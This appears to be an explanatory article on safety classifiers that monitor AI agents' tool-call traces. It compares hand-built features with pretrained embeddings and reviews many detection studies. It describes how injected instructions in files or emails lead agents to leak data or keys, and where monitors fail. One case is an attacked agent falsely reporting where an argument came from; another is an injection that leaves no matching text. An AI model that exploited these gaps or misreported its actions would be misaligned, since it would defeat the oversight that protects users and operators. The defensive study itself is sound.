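# Hand-built features and pretrained representations in safety classifiers for AI agent actions

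## What a safety classifier for agent actions reads and decides

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, carries out a task by calling other programs, known as tools, to do things such as list a folder, run a command or send an email. A safety classifier for agent actions is a separate program that takes the record of those calls and assigns it a label or a score for being unsafe. Operators use such classifiers to block dangerous actions, end sessions or find past incidents in logs. Developers can present the record to the classifier in two ways. They can use hand-built features, which are quantities they think matter, such as the number of emails sent or whether a recipient works outside the organisation. Or they can pass the text of the record through a pretrained model, one trained earlier on a large amount of general data, and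 give the classifier the numbers it produces. The question is what developers gain and lose by choosing the classifier's inputs themselves instead of using a pretrained model to produce them.

### The trace

A tool call is one request by the agent, with a tool name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In a sample call from its specification (2026), the agent calls the tool get_weather with the argument "New York", and the reply contains the temperature, the conditions and an error flag. A trace is the ordered record of one session's calls, arguments and responses, with their times and sizes. Many papers call it a trajectory.

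Some traces contain more than tool calls and their results. In *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of agent sessions, system messages define what the agent can do, user messages give its instructions, agent messages contain a thought and an action, and environment messages contain the results. *AgentDoG* (2026) represents a trace more simply, as a sequence of steps *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each a pair of an action and an observation.

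Two invented sessions differ only in who receives an email. In session A, the agent calls list_files once, read_file three times and then send_email, which sends the text of the files to omar@mailbox.example, an address outside the company. Session B has the same calls in the same order, with the same files, responses, times and sizes, but the email goes to lena@northco.example, a colleague whom the company allows to have the files. Both addresses have 20 characters, so the arguments are also the same length. Session A is unsafe and session B is safe. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) also uses read_file followed by send_email to illustrate data theft.

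How much a classifier can learn from a trace depends on who recorded it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most systems record from inside the agent's own framework, using wrappers around each model call and tool call. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system. Interception also covers activity outside the framework, but someone must then match each event to its agent and task. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by default, the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. If the agent in session A left the email out of its log, the trace would show only a folder listing and three file reads, and neither kind of classifier could recover the missing step.

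Operators also leave data out of the record, often for good reasons. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for monitoring data, includes fields for a tool's name, arguments, result and call identifier, and warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the chat history, including its tool calls and responses, opt-in. An operator who keeps tool names and sizes but no arguments has the same record for session A and session B.

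Even a complete record of the traffic may lack the fact that makes session B safe. TinyFish, in a commentary on MCP, notes that a call has no field for who authorised it or under what policy. Wang and colleagues found that logs record permissions and reasoning less consistently than inputs and outputs. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) offers a proof that audit logs and causal tracing alone cannot, in general, show which actions belong to which grant of authority. To separate A from B, a classifier therefore needs either a fact from outside the trace, such as a permission list, or a clue in the text that correlates with permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and that deployers protect those logs against tampering.

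### Before, during or after the session

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails, programs that approve or block an agent's next action before it runs. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". After a block, the agent may try again up to twice. In session A, a guardrail would see the recipient in the proposed call before the email is sent. Checking an action before it runs does not guarantee a large gain in safety, though. On 45 desktop tasks with added hazards, the strongest guardrail lowered unsafe completions from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and safe successes stayed at 62.2%.

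A classifier that runs during the session scores the trace as it grows. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) takes this approach and adds a circuit breaker that can halt a session partway. *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates each action using the user's request and the history so far, which helps when no single call looks alarming.

A classifier that runs after the session can read the whole trace. Zavrak's detector waits until every tool call has finished, so it suits compliance audits and incident investigations but cannot block actions. Timing also limits which features a designer can use. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) presents a detector for real-time monitoring, but some of its features, such as total execution time, are not final until the trace ends.

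### Four steps from record to decision

Sanna divides the detector into trace collection, feature extraction and classification. With the decision that follows, this makes four steps:

1. Record: software stores the trace.
2. Representation: code or a pretrained model turns the trace into numbers.
3. Classifier: a trained program turns the numbers into a score.
4. Decision: a rule, usually a threshold, turns the score into an action such as allow, block or send to a person.

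Hand-built features and pretrained models are alternative ways to represent an agent's trace as input to a safety classifier. A clean comparison of the two changes only the representation and keeps the trace, the classifier and the decision rule fixed.

Hand-built features are either structural or domain features. Structural features describe tool names, counts, order, timing and sizes, but not content. Domain features encode knowledge of what makes an action risky, such as a recipient outside the organisation or a file path beyond the permitted folder. Sanna's list of 51 features is mostly structural, with step durations, repeated tool sequences and output sizes, but it also includes a count of attempts to use restricted tools. Sessions A and B have identical structural features, so any classifier that receives only those must give both sessions the same score. One domain feature, "recipient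 is outside the company", is enough to distinguish them.

The basic pretrained representation is the embedding, a vector of numbers that a pretrained model computes for a text, with similar meanings placed close together. Zavrak and *TripletAD* (2026) both use a small sentence model that produces 384 numbers per text. Since a trace has many steps, designers often pool the step vectors, which means combining them into one by taking the mean or the maximum. TF-IDF falls between hand-built features and embeddings. It counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. Because it uses the content of the trace without a pretrained model, it helps to show whether an embedding outperforms hand-built features because of its pretraining or only because it has access to the text.

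The classifier is often a tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the input numbers. Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost accept both hand-built features and embeddings. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compares this kind of readout, layer by layer, with safety models' output scores. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the trace and states a verdict, combining representation and classification in one step.

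### Attack, unauthorised action, malfunction

Two detectors can both have high reported accuracy at finding "unsafe" traces but have learned to find different things, because researchers variously train on labels for malicious attacks, for unauthorised or harmful actions, and for plain malfunctions. The leak in Session A could fall under any of these. It is an attack if somebody planted the outside address in one of the files, an unauthorised action if the agent chose the address with no attacker involved, and a malfunction if the agent misread an address book.

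Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 sessions labelled benign and 3,797 labelled as attacks because an adversary altered the arguments, the responses or both. The labels don't depend on what the agent did next. Sanna's dataset has 599 benign traces and 599 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. To count as a backdoor trace, a session had to show an attempted malicious action and have at least two features more than one standard deviation from the benign average. This rule favours the hand-built features because it removes attacks they would miss. If session B is typical of the benign traces, session A would not have qualified as a backdoor trace.

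Labels for unauthorised or harmful actions depend on what the agent does. In *HazardAuditor* (2026), a trace is unsafe if and only if at least one tool call, or something else the agent produced, is an unauthorised action. An agent that refuses a planted instruction to send out credentials is safe, while one that makes the call is unsafe even if the call fails. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses the same rule, and *StepGuard* adds that sensitive tools are not unsafe in themselves. *PROACT-Agent* instead instructs evaluators to treat a step as unsafe when a tool returns highly dangerous or poisoned content, even if the user's request was harmless. An agent that refuses a planted instruction may therefore count as attacked in one dataset, safe in another and unsafe in a third. Hazards can also arise without an attacker. In *OSGuard*, they come from ordinary requests that an agent carries out too broadly,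 for instance by deleting a whole browsing history when the user asked to clear only YouTube's.

Malfunction labels mark errors whether or not they harm anyone. *TripletAD* looks for the failing step in 1,210 traces of household tasks and questions about videos, where a wrong step spoils the answer but endangers nobody. A malfunctioning agent can also appear safe. For example, an agent that cannot download a confidential file has not shown that it would protect the file. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenAgentSafety* that agents failed in roughly 35% to 49% of tasks before they reached the dangerous part, and gave those traces a separate label.

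Studies mix these labels, sometimes within one experiment. *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 traces, includes wrong tool parameters and false information among its unsafe behaviours. Zavrak treats ATBench's "safe" label as "benign" and its "unsafe" label as "attack", so an agent's mistake can be labelled an attack. Of nine anomaly-detection studies that Wang and colleagues compared, five cover safety risks, two cover execution failures and two cover both. A result for one kind of label is weak evidence about another. For example, slow or repetitive tool use may well indicate that an agent is stuck, but it doesn't show whether Omar should receive the files.

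The measured rate of unsafe behaviour also depends on how sessions are labelled. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked each session with a script that inspects the final state of files and websites, and with an LLM judge that reads the trace. For agents running o3-mini, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 72.7% of the sessions that reached a dangerous point and the script in 32.3%, partly because the script misses failed attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4, both methods gave 49.1%, but in 15.0% of cases the judge rated a session safe when the script had found real damage.

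### Measures and splits

The numbers for most of the measures come from DeAction, a guardrail from earlier work. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran it on 324 proposed actions. Human annotators had marked 128 as unsafe and the other 196 as allowed or unrelated, which both count as safe in the table below. The published rates imply that DeAction flagged about 33 actions as unsafe, about 27 of them correctly.

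| Measure | Meaning | DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags | 27 / 128 = 0.21 |
| False positive rate | Share of safe cases that the classifier flags | 6 / 196 = 0.03 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are unsafe | 27 / 33 = 0.82 |
| F1, unsafe class | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.82 × 0.21 / (0.82 + 0.21) = 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean F1 over the classes, each with equal weight | (0.71 + 0.63 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.56 |

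DeAction had a precision of 0.82 but did not assign the label "unsafe" to about four in five unsafe actions. Not all of these would have run, because the published rates imply that DeAction labeled many of them "unrelated", which also blocks the action in OSGuard. Precision also depends on how common unsafe cases are, and they are likely to be much rarer in real traffic than 128 in 324.

Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. Suppose two unsafe traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 / 6 = 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a classifier with only structural features, which scores sessions A and B the same, gets an AUROC of 0.5 on them, the same as random guessing.

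Any of these numbers can be misleading if the test cases are too similar to the training cases. A disjoint split keeps whole tasks, sources or agent models out of the training data. Zavrak measured the effect on RAS-Eval with a classifier that received tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. Its AUROC was 0.898 under a random split but 0.640 when the training and test tasks were separate. Different tasks use different tools, and the classifier had largely learned to recognise the tasks. *TripletAD* uses a less strict split than one by task. It keeps all the steps of a trace together, but traces of similar tasks can still appear in both the training and test data. Sanna trains on traces from one language model and tests on traces from five others to measure whether a detector still works when the agent changes.

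## How hand-built features are computed from a trace

An agent's log is text, usually nested records of very different lengths, but a tree ensemble takes one row of numbers per trace, always with the same columns. To build features by hand, a developer writes code that converts the log into such a row. The code parses the log, standardizes tool names, computes the features, handles missing values and, for some classifiers, rescales the results before training.

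### Parsing the log and normalising names

The code first copies the log into a fixed schema that lists the fields every call should have: position, tool name, arguments, response, start time, duration and error status. Monitoring software often stores a session as spans, each of which records one operation, its timing and a pointer to the operation that triggered it. In the data collected for *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each request to an agent is a span, and the tool calls and LLM calls it triggered are its child spans.

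Hand-built features use only a small part of a raw log. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, reduced one span of 13,802 characters to a single line of 245. The line holds an identifier, the type of operation, its name, its status, its duration, the size of its output, the number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. Their traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, the word fragments that an LLM processes. The largest had about 638,000, which the shorter format cut by roughly a factor of ten. The format includes measurements but leaves the classifier to determine whether any of them is abnormal. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses even less information. It takes only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, recorded at a gateway, because operators often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning.

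Next, developers map different names for the same kind of tool, such as send_email on one email server and sendMail on another, to one name or to a role. Otherwise, the classifier has to learn about each tool separately. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), a defence against instructions that attackers hide in emails, files and web pages, sorts tools into retrieval tools, which read data, and action tools, which change something. It also separates retrieval tools that return the system's own data, such as get_contacts, from those that return text outsiders can write, such as read_emails.

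Someone has to maintain this mapping, because the names of log fields change as well. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a series of changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems, including the replacement of the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name in version 1.37. According to OpenTelemetry, existing logging software keeps producing the older format by default, so a company with two agents may receive both formats. A parser that looks only for the old name will treat the field as empty in the new format and continue without crashing.

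### Counts, order, timing, sizes and data flow

Session A from the previous section has five calls: list_files, read_file three times (for three different files) and send_email. The simplest features are counts, which for this session are five calls and three distinct tools.

Order features use transitions, which are pairs of consecutive tools. Transition entropy measures how varied these pairs are:

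H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each transition's share of all transitions. Session A has four: list_files to read_file once (1/4), read_file to read_file twice (1/2) and read_file to send_email once (1/4). Its entropy is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. An agent that made the same transition over and over would get 0. Four transitions can reach at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and longer sessions can reach more, so raw entropy partly duplicates the call count. Dividing by the maximum, which gives 0.75 here, reduces the overlap.

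There are several ways to define repetition. A common one is the share of calls that go to a tool the agent has already used:

R = 1 − (distinct tools / calls) = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

This formula gives the same value to an agent that reads three files and to a stuck agent that reads one file three times. Zhang and colleagues count only calls that share both a tool name and an input, and treat three of those as a loop. Session A contains no loop by that definition.

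Timing features include the duration of each call, the delays between calls and the total time. Their quality depends on which span the developer measures. Zhang and colleagues added a delay of about 15 seconds to individual tool calls, and those spans grew by a median of 15.0 seconds. When they added the same delay to a request from one agent to another, the span's duration changed by between −3 and +26 seconds, because it also covered the second agent's work, which varied from run to run.

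Size features record the lengths of arguments and responses, or the number of tokens. A raw length often means little without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues define an oversized response as one more than 1.3 times as long as the response in a fault-free run of the same task. This comparison is easy in a laboratory, but an operator seldom has a fault-free run of the same request.

Data-flow features link calls by checking whether something that one tool returned turns up in what the agent passes to another. Zavrak uses an exact rule. For an earlier call i and a later call j:

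D(i, j) = 1 if the arguments of call j contain either the first 50 characters of response i or any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. Otherwise, D(i, j) = 0.

In session A the email contains the text of the three files, so D = 1 for each pair of read_file and send_email, and the flag for "data flows from a file to an email" equals 1. The rule finds these links only if the files are short, because it skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches. It would also miss a summary that used none of the matched words. Zavrak tried windows of up to 500 characters instead of 50 and got the same number of links, because the word match already caught everything the longer match could.

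Finally, a domain feature compares the recipient with a list of the company's own email domains:

O = 1 if the recipient's domain is not on the list; otherwise O = 0.

| Feature | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct tools | 3 | 3 |
| Transition entropy | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Repetition | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Longest run of one tool | 3 | 3 |
| Length of recipient's address | 20 | 20 |
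| Data flows from a file to an email | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient outside the company | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row separates the leak from the permitted email. The data-flow flag uses content, but both sessions send the same text, so it has the same value in each. The fingerprint that Zavrak computes from the arguments would almost certainly differ, because the arguments differ. But it is a hash reduced to one of 10,000 values, so two similar addresses get unrelated numbers. A classifier could memorise the number for Omar's email, but that would not help it classify emails to other outside recipients.

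The detector in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) recomputes its features after every step, which takes a median of 674 microseconds. The paper's results suggest that the order of steps helps detection much only when the sequence is long enough. Across 1,002 sessions with injected faults, a detector with memory of earlier steps had a detection rate 0.09 higher than one without memory when at most three steps followed the fault, and 0.40 higher when nine or more did. A session with five calls, like A or B, provides little data for features based on order.

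### Missing values, scaling and training

Careless code often treats a missing value as zero. If the operator's log omits arguments, the recipient field in session A is empty, and code that sets O to 0 by default gives the classifier the value that means "inside the company". A third value for "unknown", or an extra column that marks missing values, avoids this. Sequeira and Iqbal go further and treat an argument whose source they cannot identify as if an attacker had supplied it. XGBoost accepts missing values directly and learns during training which branch to send them down, but that choice may be wrong if fields later go missing for a different reason.

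How much a gap matters also depends on the task. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of whether logs contain enough information for diagnosis, notes that the fields needed to detect a failure may not be enough to find the step where it began. A standard schema can also drop the link between a step and the earlier information the model relied on.

Features come in different units, such as seconds, characters and counts. Sanna's backdoor detector standardises all its features with z-scores, z = (x − mean) / standard deviation. If training sessions had an average of two file reads with a standard deviation of one, the three reads in session A would become z = 1. Support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary through the feature space, need this step because a feature measured in thousands would otherwise dominate. Tree ensembles don't need it because each split depends only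 on which values lie above a cut-off. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training traces alone, or information about the test set leaks into training.

The last step is to train a classifier on the rows. If the developer has labels for normal and faulty traces, they can use a tree ensemble. If only normal traces are available, a one-class method can learn what they look like and flag traces that differ. Support vector data description (SVDD), for instance, fits the tightest boundary it can around the normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it.

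### The IBM silent-failure study

Pathak and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, used this whole procedure to detect "silent" failures, in which an agent malfunctions without reporting an error that stops the run. They built two datasets, one from a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and the other from a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. To get varied behaviour, they changed the user's prompt, the quality of the system prompt and the language model.

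From each trace they extracted 16 features in five groups:

- the number of tokens that went into and came out of the LLM;
- latency, per call and in total;
- the path, including the sequence of calls, its length and the number of different agents and tools;
- prompts and context, such as prompt length;
- the versions of the models or tools.

They labelled a trace as an anomaly if it showed drift (the agent departed from the path an expert expected for that prompt), a cycle or an error. They used 70% of the traces for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. XGBoost had the highest accuracy on both datasets. The false alarms in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

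| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | XGBoost | 98.0% | 13 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
| Stock market | SVDD | 96.5% | 16 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| Research and writing | XGBoost | 94.8% | 1 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| Research and writing | SVDD | 89.6% | 2 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

In a ranking of features by influence, path features (the number of tools, total steps, unique steps and agents) ranked highest for both classifiers, above duration and prompt similarity.

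These scores are good, even compared with the 62% and 64% that a program would get by calling every trace an anomaly. SVDD's are arguably more interesting because it fits its boundary only to normal traces, although it wrongly flagged a quarter of the normal research traces. But the labels make the task much easier than it sounds. Pathak and colleagues counted a cycle whenever any agent or tool ran more than once in a session. A trace with more total steps than unique steps must contain a repeat, so two of the highest-ranked features nearly give the label away. Since normal traces by definition contain no cycles, a one-line rule that flags repeated tools would find every cycle with no false alarms. Cycles make up 1,484 of the 2,921 anomalies in the stock-market data, or 51%. The rule would also label both session A and session B as anomalies, because the agent reads three files.

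Errors are similarly easy to detect, since their label comes from a status field in the trace. That leaves drift, which is closest to what people would mean by a silent failure. The published counts overlap, so they show only that between 192 and 1,437 stock-market anomalies involved drift alone. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed anomalies included shorter paths that drifted without a cycle or an error and had feature values close to those of normal traces. If all 13 of XGBoost's misses were of this kind, and the test set had the same mix of anomalies as the full dataset, XGBoost missed between 6% and 45% of the anomalies that involved drift alone, even though its overall accuracy was 98%.

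Another concern is that the paper does not say whether all traces from the same user prompt were kept on the same side of the train-test split. The stock-market data has 525 user prompts, each run with three system prompts and three models, so every prompt appears in about nine traces. Under a purely random split, nearly every test trace would share its prompt and expected path with a training trace. Prompt length alone might then help a classifier identify the prompt and predict its usual label.

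The paper's stated total of 4,275 traces is also inconsistent with its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces. These add up to 4,725, which also equals 525 × 3 × 3. The test results fit the larger number, so the stated total probably has two digits swapped. This does not affect the findings. The paper's comparison with human annotators is more misleading. Pathak and colleagues note that their classifiers beat the agreement between annotators, which was 80.6% on the research dataset. But that figure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy.

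The study supports the fairly narrow claim that path counts are enough to recover labels that depend heavily on path counts. It tested this in two systems, on malfunctions rather than attacks. It includes no embedding baseline, so it gives no evidence that hand-built features beat pretrained ones.

Labels restate the features in other datasets too. Sanna requires a backdoor trace to deviate on at least two features, which has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues checked that each injected fault had left its expected signal in the trace, and for loops that signal was three identical calls. A rule that flags three identical calls would therefore find all 25 loops in their data. They left rule-based detectors to future work and tested five LLM judges, which were given the repeat count but still listed "loop" among their top three guesses in only 2 to 12 of the 25 traces. Counting is plainly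 a task for code, but a fair test of the rule would need loops labelled without using the count.

### Where domain features come from

The outside-recipient feature was easy to invent because the leak was already known. In practice developers draw on past incidents, threat models and permissions.

Developers can learn from an incident that a combination of ordinary actions is harmful. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks the key. They observed that an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku could do this. Neither the copy nor the upload looks wrong by itself, but a developer who knew of the case could write a feature for "publishes a file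 that came from outside the project".

Permissions give more direct features. Adam and colleagues describe a policy that lets an agent write only to its workspace folder. The agent can write to `workspace/test/tests.py`, but probably not to the user's shell settings in `.bashrc`. The feature is 1 if the path lies outside the permitted folder. The code has to resolve the path before checking it, because `workspace/../.bashrc` starts with the permitted folder's name but points outside that folder.

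A threat model states who might attack, what they control and what the designers trust. Sequeira and Iqbal trust the user and the tools' code but not the text that comes back from emails, files and websites. An attacker who plants instructions there can choose any wording, but the values the attacker wants the agent to use, such as an account number, have to enter through an untrusted source. They therefore record where every argument came from and compute 17 features from this record. Several cover position and order. The more distinctive ones include:

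- untrusted share = arguments with at least one untrusted source / arguments with a stated source;
- prompt share = arguments whose value appears word for word in the user's request / all arguments;
- untrusted depth = the longest chain of consecutive untrusted sources behind any argument;
- value match = the number of arguments, at least three characters long, whose value appears word for word in an earlier untrusted response.

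Suppose somebody planted Omar's address in one of the files in session A, and in session B the user typed Lena's address into the request. The email has two arguments, a recipient and a body, and in both sessions the body comes from the files. If the company treats those files as untrusted, the share of arguments from untrusted sources is 2/2 in session A and 1/2 in session B. This share gives a second way to tell the sessions apart. Computing it requires the user's request and a reliable record of sources, but no list of company domains.

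Sequeira and Iqbal tested the features on 5,380 traces from seven agents, including a banking agent and a shopping agent. An XGBoost classifier using the 17 features and a list of argument values from earlier harmless sessions let through 93.7% of benign traces and blocked 96.3% of attacks. These rates exclude the 3.1% of traces it left undecided. The full system, which uses an LLM judge for undecided cases, was tested on a smaller dataset with three wordings of the planted instruction. It blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks, depending on the wording. This narrow range fits the claim that the features do not depend on wording, though two of the three wordings had fewer than 80 attacks each.

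The weak point is the record of sources, because the agent fills it in itself. The system adds fields to each tool call, asks the LLM to state where each value came from, and strips the fields out before the tool runs. An agent under an attacker's influence could state that Omar's address came from the user. The value match guards against this by searching the raw text of earlier responses, but Sequeira and Iqbal accept that such checks reduce the dependence on self-reporting without removing it.

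Work on such records is recent, and much of it has not been peer reviewed. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on what they call execution provenance, a graph of which steps and data influenced which others. None of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain. The unreviewed papers, which include *Agent-Sentry*, are concentrated in runtime enforcement and information-flow auditing. The review also warns that a tool's output can influence an agent's action without justifying it. A provenance feature can therefore show where Omar's address came from, but not whether he should have the files.

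### How domain features break

A domain feature covers the harm its author anticipated. Before anyone saw the leaked key, no one had a particular reason to write a feature for copied files that reach GitHub. Without that feature, a classifier would have had only the two ordinary calls as evidence.

The assumptions behind a feature can also be wrong. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes attacks in which the injected action need not take any value from an untrusted source, although Sequeira and Iqbal state that it always takes at least one. For example, an untrusted email could make the agent run a tool whenever a message mentions "urgent". The email then determines whether the tool runs, but no value has to pass from it into the tool's arguments, so a flag that depends on matching text would stay at 0.

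Benign behaviour can also trigger a feature. Most prompts in the main *Agent-Sentry* dataset state at least one sensitive detail, such as the account to pay. In an older set of tasks, users write requests like "read payments.txt and pay the bill", so the account number legitimately comes from a file. When Sequeira and Iqbal applied their trained system to those tasks, the share of benign traces it let through fell from 96.4% to 64.4%, partly because the tool sequences were unfamiliar and partly because a feature no longer indicated what it had in training.

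Lists of approved values have a similar limit. In one of the workspace tasks, the user wants to email lily.white@gmail.com, and in another, an attacker plants an instruction to send her a message. Progent, an earlier system that enforces written policies, must either allow her address and let the attack through or ban it and block the real request. The outside-recipient feature would fail in the same way if session A's attacker had picked a colleague who was not supposed to see the files.

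Renaming arguments can cause failures that are easy to overlook. *Agent-Sentry* has a list of 21 sensitive argument names, which includes "recipient" and "recipients" but not "to". If a new email tool used "to" for this field, the counts that rely on the list would leave it out until somebody added the name. One of the 17 features also searches argument values for patterns such as email addresses, whatever the argument's name. This reduces the problem for addresses, but not for file identifiers with no fixed format.

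A trace may not record everything a tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a write_file tool that saves a file as described but also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. The trace contains the path and the content but not the transfer to the metrics service, so no feature computed from the trace can detect it. They propose analysing the tool's code to find such effects.

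A wrong policy decision can leave just as little evidence in the trace. Zhang and colleagues forced guardrails to approve requests that they should have blocked. Each resulting trace contained a "pass" that looked like any other, and each of the five LLM judges named this fault among its top three guesses in at most 1 of 25 traces. Giving the judges a fault-free trace of the same task for comparison did not help, because that trace also contained a "pass". A hand-built feature would do no better unless its code could access the policy and work out what the guardrail should have decided.

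## How pretrained models represent the same trace

A feature that looks for an argument called "recipient" finds nothing when a new email tool uses "to" instead. Pretrained models largely avoid this problem because they take the tool call as text. Their training data contained many ways of naming the person who receives an email, so send_email and sendMail tend to get similar representations without anyone writing a mapping. They can also pick up dangers that no developer anticipated. For instance, a language model may recognise the private key in the earlier GitHub example. However, a model that accepts a new tool without new code may still misjudge what the tool does.

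Developers use pretrained models in four main ways, which the table lists roughly in order of running cost.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the developer trains | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings with pooling | Text of each step | One vector per trace | Only the classifier that scores the vector | The trace and a sentence encoder |
| Encoder trained on traces | Text of each step, often with the user's task | A vector or a score | The encoder, or a network on top of it | The same, plus a collection of traces |
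| Probe | A language model's activations | A score | A small classifier | The model's internals and the exact prompt |
| LLM judge or guard model | Instructions and the text of the trace | A verdict, sometimes with a reason or a step number | Nothing for a judge; some or all weights for a guard model | The trace and a language model |

### Frozen embeddings and pooling

The method that takes the least compute uses a frozen sentence encoder, meaning one left unchanged from its release. The encoder embeds the text of each step, and a classifier scores the pooled vector. This works for any agent whose traces the operator can read, including agents that run on another company's model.

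For sessions A and B, the encoder produces five vectors each. The first four are identical, and the fifth differs only because one email goes to Omar and the other to Lena. That difference is probably small, since the email also contains the text of three files and the address is only 20 characters. If the files are long, the address may have no effect, because sentence encoders cut off text beyond a fixed length. The encoder also has no information about which domain belongs to the company, so the classifier would have to learn from labelled traces that northco.example tends to appear in safe ones.

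Mean pooling then shrinks the difference further. Suppose that, along one direction in the embedding space, normal steps vary around their average with standard deviation σ, and one unsafe step is shifted by a distance d. In a trace of n steps, the shift moves the mean by d/n. The random variation shrinks too, but more slowly. If the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of their mean is σ/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore:

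(d/n) / (σ/√n) = (d/σ) × 1/√n

The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.45 of its single-step value at 5 steps and to 0.22 at 20 steps. If the unsafe step is shifted by three standard deviations and the noise is normally distributed, a classifier that uses the right direction has an AUROC of Φ(ratio/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It would score 0.98 on single steps, 0.83 on pooled traces of 5 steps and 0.68 on pooled traces of 20.

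Real traces can be easier or harder than this. If k steps have the same shift, the signal is k times as large. But steps in the same trace are rarely independent. A banking session differs from a travel session at nearly every step, and averaging does not remove a difference that all the steps share. Where such differences dominate the noise, the ratio falls faster, as 1/n.

Max pooling keeps the highest value of each coordinate, so it does not divide the shift by n, but the highest value among ordinary steps also rises as the trace gets longer. With normally distributed noise, it averages about 1.2σ above the mean for 5 steps and 1.9σ for 20. A shift of 3σ in one coordinate would usually still stand out, but the same shift spread over 384 coordinates could be too small to distinguish from the noise in any one of them.

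Dilution matters for safety because harm often depends on very few steps. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behaviour in long traces, points out that an intermediate step, such as a hidden data transfer, can make a trace unsafe even when the agent's final reply looks harmless.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested mean-pooled embeddings with three outlier detectors. The first, an isolation forest, looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The second, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around normal examples. The third, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress and rebuild normal examples and flags inputs it rebuilds badly. The normal traces came from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal traces, such as closing the music app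 in the middle of a request for new music.

The test contained 1,000 normal traces and 836 anomalies. The first row below is calculated from those counts and shows how a program that flagged every trace would score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every trace | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Pooled embeddings, isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Pooled embeddings, one-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
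| Pooled embeddings, VAE | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| LLM judge, Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Two of the three pooled methods did worse than flagging everything. Advani attributes this to averaging, and the derivation above makes that plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. It did not test max pooling or a detector that scores steps one at a time. The three detectors also learned without labelled anomalies, and a supervised classifier on the same vectors might have done much better.

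### Encoders trained on traces

A developer can also train the encoder further so that distances between vectors reflect something relevant to the task. Advani first did this with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Each matching pair was a user's task and the trace of the agent carrying it out, so an unsuitable step should move the trace's vector away from the task's. This training raised F1 to about 0.82, but the tuned encoder performed poorly when the trace format changed and still did not represent the order of steps.

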